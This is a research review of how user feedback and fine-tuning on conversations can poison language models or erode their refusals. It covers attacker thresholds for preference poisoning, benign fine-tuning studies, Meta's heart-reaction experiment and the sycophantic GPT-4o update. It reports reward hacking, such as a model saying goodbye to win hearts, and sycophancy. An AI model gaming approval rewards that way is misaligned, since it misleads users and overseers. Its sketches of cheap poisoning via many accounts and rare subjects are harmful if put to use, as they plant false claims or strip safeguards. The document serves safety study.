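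Estimates of how much poisoned feedback an attacker needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO, and other work in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to make two small models disparage AI whenever the subject came up, but had only limited success. The learned preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote to new prompts. This may be because DPO rewards a wider gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers, and the gap can widen without the preferred answer becoming likely.

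Part of the variation comes from what the attacker can change. The 0.3% result relied on methods for selecting which labels to flip, but ordinary users can only add their own ratings, not alter other people's. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work which found that attackers who only add data may need a large number of poisoned examples to mislead the model. The lowest thresholds are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user could achieve.

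### Dilution on a large service

Experiments suggest that a large volume of honest feedback does little on its own to protect a model from a few hundred malicious votes. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the invented financial news 73% of the time. Souly and colleagues found that the success of their fine-tuning backdoor depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly changed as they increased the ordinary data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

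In both experiments, though, the added data did little to contradict the attacker. Hillel and colleagues took theirs from a general-purpose dataset and suspect that it failed to cancel the poisoned votes because it was mostly unrelated to them. They did not test what happens when many honest users rate answers on the same subject as the poisoned votes. Those users could easily outvote an attacker on a popular subject, but there may be almost none of them on a rare one.

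Suppose a chatbot gives 20,000 answers about a small company. If users leave hearts as rarely as they do on Meta AI, those answers will get about 20 honest hearts. An attacker then adds 200 hearts to answers that contain a false claim about the company. In a training set like Meta's, which had about 100,000 hearts, the attacker's hearts would make up only 0.2% of the total but 91% of those on answers about the company.

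Harmful requests are also a small part of normal traffic, and sincere users often approve when a model complies with them, so an attacker might not even have to outvote those users. A few hundred ordinary complaints about refusals were enough to mislead the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained. Deliberate votes in similar numbers could plausibly do similar damage, though nobody has shown this on a commercial service.

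Large services can limit how much each account's feedback counts. If the developer in the example accepted no more than five hearts per account, the attacker would need 40 accounts instead of one. Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports, and Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large campaigns in a few months in which spammers reported masses of spam as legitimate mail. Bursztein recommends capping each user's share of the training data, but notes that limits on accounts have fuelled a black market in fake and stolen ones.

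Language models make fake users cheaper to run. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) used automated agents posing as users to poison chatbots that retrain on recent conversations. *Optimus* (2025) cites their work as evidence that an attack can succeed when toxic conversations make up only about 1% of the training set. Attackers could also weaken existing defences considerably by adapting to them. Filters that judge each user's record have less data on each user when an attacker casts a few votes from each of many accounts, or when most honest users have rated only one or two answers.

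What an attacker has to do also depends on how the developer uses the votes. If votes only train a reward model that ranks new answers, as with Meta's character chatbots, the attacker has to skew the reward model. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested this type of attack, using poisoned preference pairs to make a model speak well of a chosen person or organization. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on whichever of its answers the poisoned reward model scored highest. After three rounds, it did what the attacker wanted on at least 95% of test prompts for most targets. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and all the attacks failed when the poisoning had shifted the reward model too little. Honest votes on the same subject might therefore be enough to stop an attack.

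Reinforcement learning that scores answers with fixed rules, such as whether code passes its tests, uses no outside preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) concludes that an attacker therefore has no labels to poison. But no simple rule can decide whether an answer to a sensitive request is acceptable.

Bursztein also recommends comparing each newly trained model with its predecessor on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it passes a fixed set of test cases. These checks should detect a broad fall in refusals if the test cases include enough harmful requests. A false claim about one small company, or a backdoor with a secret trigger, would probably go undetected unless someone tested for it.

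## Fine-tuning on user conversations and the loss of refusals

A model can lose refusals during retraining even if no user acts in bad faith and every training example is harmless. Researchers first showed this with supervised fine-tuning. Developers such as Meta remove unsafe material from users' conversations before fine-tuning on them, but these results suggest that such filtering is not enough to protect refusals.

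### Early experiments and later models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models that had already been through safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and each model went through the data once. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions under the same system prompt, and GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the harmfulness rate, here the share of answers rated 5.

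| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Every test instruction was harmful, so these increases reflect eroded safety training, not fewer needless refusals. Deliberately harmful data did much more damage. Ten such examples, repeated five times, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. After fine-tuning on harmless data, both models lost more refusals on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, perhaps because their original safety training had covered those subjects less well.

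Higher learning rates and smaller batches also generally led to more harmful answers from Llama-2. A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each training step, and a smaller batch bases each step on fewer examples. More passes through the data did not necessarily lead to more harmful answers. Qi and colleagues suspect that training too long on one dataset makes a model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

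Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. For most versions they used LoRA, which reduces compute by training only a small set of added weights. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

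Fine-tuning on general instructions, as in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, weakened refusals the most. In LoRA runs on the seven models of the main comparison, Alpaca weakened refusals by that standard in all 21 cases, with a median rise of 22 points in compliance with harmful requests, and Dolly did so in 18. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, though the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Fine-tuning all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did, leaving two models that complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Conversations with a general chatbot probably resemble Alpaca and Dolly more than they resemble an exam, so fine-tuning on them may be riskier.

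The size of the effect is hard to predict. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, compliance differed by up to 26 points. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and its average harmfulness score on one test rose only from 1.01 to 1.13 on a five-point scale. In Cao and colleagues' study, the same model went from complying with 0.7% of harmful requests to at least 34% whenever its refusals weakened. Wang and colleagues used half the learning rate, fewer examples and fewer added weights. Any of these differences, or the cleaning of the data, could explain the gap.

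### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Why would a collection of recipes, summaries and trivia answers affect refusals at all? One explanation starts from how formulaic refusals are. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes these opening tokens and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. They call this shallow alignment. It is easiest to see by splitting a harmful answer into its opening and the remainder:

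P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(remainder, given that opening)

Safety training can make a harmful response very unlikely by reducing only the chance of a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues point out that the usual methods do little to train models to stop after such an opening. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, rather than halfway through a set of instructions. During reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces few harmful continuations for the reward to penalize.

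Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers made base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, so a refusing opening was almost enough to make a model without safety training look safe. In the second, they gave the chat version of Llama-2 the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. It produced a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 51.5% when given ten.

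Most responses in ordinary fine-tuning data start answering immediately, so training on them probably makes such openings more likely in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training has reduced the share of harmful requests a model starts to answer to 1%, and that the model finishes half of the harmful answers it starts. Its harmfulness rate is then 0.5%. If fine-tuning on harmless answers raises the share it starts to answer to 30%, the harmfulness rate rises to 15%, although the model has learned nothing new about causing harm.

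Qi and colleagues tested whether changes to the opening of a response cause the loss of refusals by repeating the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on later tokens. Training Llama-2 to summarize chat conversations had raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well. This is good evidence that changes to the opening contribute to the loss, at least for Llama-2.

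Gemma is a partial counterexample. Its refusals were just as formulaic, opening with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time, yet training on the same summaries barely changed its harmfulness rate (1.8% before, 2.0% after). Shallow alignment may make refusals easy to lose, but it does not determine whether a particular dataset will remove them.

### Harmless examples with outsized effects

A second explanation is that a few unusual examples cause most of the loss of safety. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, estimated how strongly each harmless example in Alpaca and Dolly would change Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights, then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples that stood out. The table gives the model's average harmfulness score after fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score was 1.18 before.

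| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The full dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 selected outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

A hundred openly harmful examples produced a score of 3.55, about the same as the harmless outliers.

At first, more than 90% of the selected examples had very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens weakened refusals sharply, which fits the account based on openings, since a three-token answer trains almost nothing else. It also made the model terse and less useful, so Guan and colleagues adjusted the selection to favour longer answers. These examples weakened refusals at least as much, so brevity alone cannot explain the effect. The researchers suggest that outliers push the weights away from the region where safety training left them. For comparison, they also tested an earlier method that selects harmless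 examples resembling harmful ones, either in how the model represents them internally or in how they would change its weights. This method had a similar effect on Llama-2.

Newer models seem less vulnerable to that earlier method. When Wang and colleagues trained three newer models on 100 Alpaca examples selected with the method, the models' average scores on one test stayed between 1.04 and 1.59.

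A pipeline could concentrate outliers by accident, for example by keeping mainly short answers that users accepted. None of these studies tested this. A simpler danger is that a filter misses some harmful conversations. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless chats made models behave unsafely more often than training on the harmless chats alone.

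### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Wang and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on how a training example changes the model's behaviour. A harmful example teaches a model to answer a request it would have refused. A proper answer to a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses teaches the same change. If the model generalises this change, it will also refuse fewer harmful requests. The researchers call this safety offset learning.

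Researchers first inserted alarming keywords into ordinary instructions, which led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many of them. They then fine-tuned the model on the altered instructions, paired with their original, harmless answers, and tested it on 520 harmful requests.

| Keywords inserted | Training requests refused before fine-tuning | Harmful requests not refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random position | 33% | 11% |
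| Four, together at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |

The two conditions with four keywords used the same words and answers. When the keywords always came at the end, the model could apparently learn to ignore whatever was there. It couldn't do this when they were scattered, and the training changed how it treated refusals in general. A single scattered keyword couldn't be ignored by position either, but it caused few refusals in the first place, so the model had little to unlearn. Each condition had only one run, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 5% and 69% is too large to dismiss.

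The main experiment used more natural requests. An automated search rewrote Alpaca instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them, and a classifier removed any that had become harmful. The original Alpaca answers stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of the rewritten instructions before training and 1.9% afterwards. Its average harmfulness score on the 520 harmful requests rose from 1.01 to 2.82, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The loss looks greater when measured by refusal phrases alone, because 94% of its answers contained none. But the score of 2.82 suggests many of those answers were vague or only mildly harmful.

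The more often the model initially refused the training requests, the more harmful its responses were after training. The researchers made four versions of the same 100 examples, which the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time before training. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. On a smaller Llama model, paraphrasing the examples without aiming for refusals had a much smaller effect than the full method.

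One important control, training on the same rewritten requests with refusals as the answers, was uninformative. If the switch from refusing to answering causes the damage, this training should not weaken safety. The resulting models did get perfect safety scores, but they also refused most harmless requests, so the scores don't show whether the switch is the cause. Wang and colleagues call this question unresolved. Something else about the rewritten requests, some of which are stilted, could therefore account for part of the effect.

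### Harmfulness stays readable inside the model

All three explanations leave open what happens inside a model that stops refusing. It may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict. A refusal rate cannot tell these possibilities apart, so Cao and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes for each token of text.

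They used linear probes. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with weights chosen so that the total is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The researchers fitted probes on the original chat models, then applied them without any changes to the 138 fine-tuned versions, using requests that had played no part in the fitting. They took readings at two points: the last token of the user's request, and the last token before the answer begins, which is part of the formatting that introduces the model's turn. For each point they computed

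d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / spread of the scores

and divided the value for the fine-tuned model by the value for the original. A ratio of 1 means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as it did before.

At the end of the request, the ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, its median was 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the rest. Less separation remained at this second point in models whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). In the weakened models, the harmful requests that were answered were also closer to harmless ones just before the answer (median 0.39) than those still refused (0.62), on a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average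 harmful request is 1.

This counts against forgetting, at least in any form that such a probe can detect. It also fits the idea of shallow alignment, since the model computes the first token of its answer at the point where the signal fades. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause. Some change just before the answer is also normal. A probe for whether a request was long or short, which is unrelated to harm, lost separation there too, though this loss tracked refusals less closely. The near-perfect scores at the end of the request are partly due to the choice of test requests. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the ratio in weakened models fell to 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer.

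In the original models, the probe just before the answer flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6%. The later signal therefore seems to track the model's tendency to refuse, whether or not refusing would be right. If so, training that weakens this signal for all requests would reduce both needless and valid refusals.

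### What complaints about refusals could teach

When users complain about a needless refusal, such as the one about killing a Python process, they give the developer a harmless request that can be paired with an answer. Wang and colleagues had to construct examples of this kind. Fine-tuning on many such complaints could plausibly weaken valid refusals too, but this is untested, since these researchers did not use real user logs. A content filter would offer little protection, because neither the request nor the answer is harmful. In their experiment, a standard safety classifier flagged none of the rewritten examples.

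Real complaints could have a stronger or weaker effect than the artificial examples. Every complaint about a refusal follows an actual refusal, whereas the model had refused only about a third of the rewritten instructions, so each real example may require a larger change. But real complaints may cluster around a few subjects, such as Linux commands or crime fiction. The model could then learn narrow exceptions for those subjects, which is what the developer wants.

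The proportion of such examples also matters. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B with sets of 1,000 training examples, varying this proportion and filling the rest of each set with ordinary harmless data.

| Share of examples rewritten to provoke refusals | Harmful requests not refused after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 72% |
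| 100% | 94% |

A general sample of conversations would fall near the top of this table, since refusals were at most about 2.5% of answers in the public chat logs and not all of them were needless. A developer trying to reduce needless refusals would collect many more of them. A fine-tuning set built from those cases could fall near the bottom unless the developer also included harmful requests paired with refusals.

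Even a low percentage of rewritten examples can remove most refusals. In another experiment, the researchers mixed 1,000 rewritten examples with 2,000 conversation summaries, and the model still failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests. When they used 2,000 maths problems instead of the summaries, it failed to refuse 56%. Both figures are far above the 15% in the table for a similar share of rewritten examples. The absolute number of examples may matter, as it did in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, or narrow tasks may dilute the effect less than varied instructions do.

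Training on preference pairs might weaken refusals more than imitation does, because DPO also trains the model away from the rejected answer, which here is the refusal.

### Meta's method for learning from follow-up messages

Jin and colleagues train on this kind of feedback with a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which pairs an answer with a version rewritten in response to the user's complaint. They took users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve. Llama also wrote the revisions. Since the users had been reacting to ChatGPT, a complaint about a refusal could follow a Llama answer that hadn't refused.

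The method includes some protection against harmful complaints. The revision prompt includes an instruction to follow safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise", so a model that would still refuse the request should produce another refusal. This safeguard is only as reliable as the rewriting model's refusals. If a developer repeated the process with each new version of the model, any erosion of refusals in one round would weaken the safeguard in the next.

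The quality filter discards a revision if it scores below the original, if the original scores below a set minimum, or if the gap between the two scores is too large. The original must also be fairly long, because the researchers treat short answers as a sign of an unclear request. Many refusals are only a sentence or two, so the length rule probably also discards most pairs that would train the model to answer what it had briefly refused, an effect the researchers do not discuss. The published version of RLHI may therefore carry less risk than the basic idea suggests, but a developer who relaxed the length rule would lose this accidental protection.

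Without filtering, training improved the model's win rate on a test based on WildChat users by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 23.4 points with filtering. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the poor quality of much user feedback, some of which is harmful or contradicts the original request.

A second version of the method does not require users to complain about an answer. A language model summarizes each user's past messages as a persona, a list of up to five points on how that person likes to be answered. The model being trained writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst form a DPO pair. If a user regularly demands answers without warnings or refusals, the persona could include that preference, and Jin and colleagues describe no separate safety score that would count against such answers.

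RLHI improved personalization, instruction-following and reasoning in the researchers' tests. In a small human study, participants preferred the retrained models to the original 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. But the researchers report no results on harmful requests and no count of needless refusals, so we can't tell from their study whether the method erodes safety. The omission matters because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost many refusals when Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca. RLHI used a much lower learning rate, which may have limited any damage, though learning rates for DPO and supervised fine-tuning are not directly comparable.

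### Imitation compared with on-policy reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from training by imitation. On-policy reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own current outputs, tends to disturb the model's other abilities less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on language models and robot-control models. At the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the new model's answers had moved from the original's, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Many different models can solve a task equally well, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting point. Imitation can end up much further away because it pulls the model towards whatever text the examples contain.

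Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, explain the difference in terms of the direction of the KL divergence. If π* is the ideal model for the new task and π is the model in training, then

imitation minimizes KL( π* ‖ π ), and reinforcement learning minimizes KL( π ‖ π* )

Imitation training averages over the ideal model's answers, so the model being trained has to spread its probability over all of them, including ones it would never have written, and it may take that probability from older behaviour. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers, so it can shift the model towards good answers to the new task while leaving other behaviour unchanged. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting only when the model could represent old and new behaviour separately. When the model could not, reinforcement learning caused slightly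 more forgetting than imitation. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the model that could represent them separately.

They also trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and measured the effect on their other abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the target task without a noticeable average drop elsewhere, while imitation caused clear losses. Two of the other tests concerned safety, but the headline results average them with tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the effect on refusals cannot be separated out from those results.

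Fresh data contributed more to the difference than the KL penalty did. Removing the penalty hardly changed the results, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Imitating answers that the original model had written before training still caused substantial forgetting, but imitating answers that the current model wrote at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it. This matters for conversation logs because they contain answers from an earlier version of the model. The longer a developer trains on a saved log, the less its answers resemble what the current model would write.

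*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters after reinforcement learning on maths or code, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Across five sets of harmful prompts, safety stayed the same or improved. However, half of the trained models had started as base models, which have little safety training to lose, so the results for models that started as chat assistants are more relevant.

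Their theory explains when such training should leave refusals alone. Let s be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and let g be the expected reward. For the optimal model under a KL penalty of weight β, the share of safe answers to a given prompt changes by

Cov( s, w ) / E[ w ],  where w = exp( g/β )

The covariance and the average refer to the model before training. If reward is unrelated to safety, the covariance is zero and the share of safe answers stays the same. A maths checker comes close to this case because it gives no reward for complying with a harmful request.

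When the reward is user approval, by contrast, the covariance can be negative, as in the earlier invented example where praise favoured compliance with harmful requests. With β = 0.1, the formula gives the same fall in refusals as before, from 50% to 31%. On-policy training can limit accidental damage to refusals, but it does not prevent this fall, because the reward itself favours compliance.

The theory also treats every prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on recipes and trivia can change how it responds to a request for malware. Even a reward that is neutral with respect to safety could therefore have side effects that the formula leaves out. Cho and colleagues cite other work in which reinforcement learning did weaken safety.

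The evidence lacks a direct comparison of how imitation and reinforcement learning affect refusals when the reward is based on what people like. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which mainly tests a form of safety training designed to survive later updates, uses a similar setup. It measures refusals of harmful requests after imitation of the Alpaca dataset, after imitation of maths solutions, and after reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences between answers. But UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4 rather than users, so the results cannot show how a reward built from real thumbs-up or heart reactions would affect refusals.

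## Adding user approval to the reward: Meta AI and GPT-4o

Developers who train on user approval usually combine it with other rewards, including a safety reward that they rely on to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Meta and OpenAI have both described the results of doing this with a live assistant. Meta ran a controlled experiment, and OpenAI released an update that it had to withdraw.

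### How a small weight can reverse a refusal

Suppose a developer scores each answer with a weighted sum of several rewards. In this invented example, complying with one harmful request scores 0.8 lower on safety than refusing, and 0.3 higher on helpfulness. The developer then adds a reward for user approval, on which complying scores 0.5 higher.

| Reward | Weight | Compliance compared with refusal | Effect on the total |
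|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.21 |
| Safety | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.24 |
| Total without approval | | | −0.03 |
| User approval | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Total with approval | | | +0.02 |

Refusal scores 0.03 higher than compliance before the change and 0.02 lower after it, although the developer did not change the safety weight. Any approval weight above 0.06 would have had the same result. For a more dangerous request, the approval weight would have to be larger. If complying lowered the safety score by 2 points instead of 0.8, the weight would have to exceed 0.78. The requests most at risk are therefore those where refusal scores only slightly higher than compliance.

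How much such a reversal matters depends on the training method. Under Lambert's formula for the optimal model with a KL penalty, the extra 0.05 multiplies the odds of compliance by only about 1.6 when β is 0.1. But rejection sampling trains only on the highest-scoring of several answers, so the size of the lead makes no difference. Suppose the model complies in 10% of its answers to this request and writes four answers each time. The approval reward raises the chance that a compliant answer is selected from 0.01%, when all four answers must comply, to 34%, when only one must.

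Meta's system picked the best of four answers this way, alongside its KL penalty. The sum in the table is a simplification, because Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts: adversarial prompts for safety, instructions and reasoning problems for helpfulness, and prompts from real traffic for user approval. The safety reward therefore did not offset the approval reward on the same answer.

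The conflict remains despite this separation. If a harmful request were among the prompts from real traffic, only the approval reward would score the answers, and nothing would penalize complying. Han and colleagues do not say whether they removed such requests. Because all three kinds of training change the same weights, training on friendly chats can also affect refusals.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

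Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions, which users leave on only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. They chose hearts after checking which reactions correlated with new users still being active in their second week. Users who gave hearts to a share of messages 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down, 7% lower. They adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but these are still correlations, and people who like chatting with an AI may both leave more hearts and stay longer.

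A heart measures something narrower than satisfaction. Users mostly left hearts in conversations where they bonded with the assistant, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, and they often used one to end a chat warmly.

The reward model that Meta trained on these reactions predicted them well. Given one message with a heart and one without, both newer than its training data, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated closely with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users (r = 0.95). However, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

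They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's own models, which differed only in the weight on hearts. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The baseline version gave hearts no weight, the moderate version 0.1 and the aggressive version 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users of its live assistant to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety results below come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

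| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of hearts in live use, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts are so rare that even the 28% gain means only about 280 more per million prompts. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of under 1% to nearly 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to a version and one user can send many prompts. Under a stricter analysis, the moderate version's gain might not be statistically significant, while the aggressive version's gain is much further from that threshold.

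The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages have no clear meaning, because the reward model's scale has no natural zero. They attribute the loss to a fixed "optimization budget", in which training for hearts leaves less for everything else.

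The retrained models also began to say goodbye more often. In the data used to train the reward model, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, since users often leave one at the end of a chat. The retrained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user's greeting was met with a reply saying it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not want. The researchers saw no such repetition in the moderate version, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled.

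Anyone reading a few conversations could notice this fault, and a simple word search could measure it. If the model had instead raised its score by complying with borderline requests slightly more often, each answer might have looked like ordinary helpfulness. The researchers would have needed harmful test prompts to detect the change.

### More safety violations at Meta

Han and colleagues knew that their reward model sometimes penalized valid refusals. They tried filtering out training examples that could cause this with a small safety classifier, but it barely helped. In the end they left hostile conversations in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

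This filter did little, whereas Peng and colleagues made a large difference by correcting 572 labels. One possible reason is that the corrected labels trained their reward model to favor valid refusals, which deleting examples can't do. Needless refusals, like the one about Python, probably earn few hearts too, and a safety filter would not remove them.

Judging by the table, the safety reward does not seem to have fully compensated. The rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one, a relative increase of 11 to 12%. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but later acknowledge that safety "regresses similarly for both candidates". They also report that hearts and safety were negatively correlated in general.

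The moderate version wrongly refused 1.1 percentage points fewer requests than the baseline, as intended, but gave unsafe answers to 1.4 points more. The aggressive version's unsafe answers rose by almost as much, while its false refusals fell by only 0.3 points. Putting more weight on hearts therefore did not reliably reduce false refusals.

These differences are small, and Han and colleagues do not report how many test prompts they used. If the three sets of results are statistically independent, they would need about 4,000 prompts per version to clearly distinguish a rise from 11.4% to 12.8% from chance. Fewer would be enough if every version answered the same prompts and mostly gave similar answers. They also report only one trained model for each weight, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the difference.

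Another reason for caution is that tripling the weight on hearts left the violation rate unchanged, though it more than tripled the loss of helpfulness. The safety reward may have prevented a further rise in violations, or the first rise may have been partly noise. Any third objective might also have had the same effect. Han and colleagues do not explain how the weights work when each reward has its own prompts, but if the weights set each task's share of the training, safety's share fell from 30% to about 27% and then 23%. Some of the rise in violations could then come from less safety training, whatever the new objective was. Training a version with the same weight on an unrelated third task would have shown whether hearts did more damage than another objective would.

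Han and colleagues also do not give the starting model's violation rate, so their results show how training with hearts compares with training without them, but not whether any version became less safe during this round. Nor did they train a version with hearts but no safety reward, which would have shown how much that reward reduced violations. They do not say how many of the extra violations came from the model refusing less often and how many were other kinds of unsafe answer.

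The safety results also come from adversarial test prompts, while hearts increased most in role-play and relationship support. Problems there are less likely to look like a request for something dangerous. The researchers did not report any test for sycophancy, and their reward model gave higher scores to warm, encouraging answers but could not detect whether they were true.

Approval and safety conflict mainly when the safe answer disappoints the user. In other cases, the same answer can serve both. When a user said they were having a bad day, the baseline version offered to listen and asked what was wrong. The version trained on hearts also said that tough times pass and offered resources for immediate support. The reward model scored this answer higher, and it may well have been the safer reply for someone in real distress.

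### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case shows what can happen when user approval becomes part of a much larger update, although the company had no controlled experiment of this kind to publish. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and by early May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. Engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it before launch.

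OpenAI finished releasing one such update on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which the company considered a possible risk to mental health. OpenAI monitored the model's behaviour over the weekend and began to withdraw the update on April 28.

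OpenAI's update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

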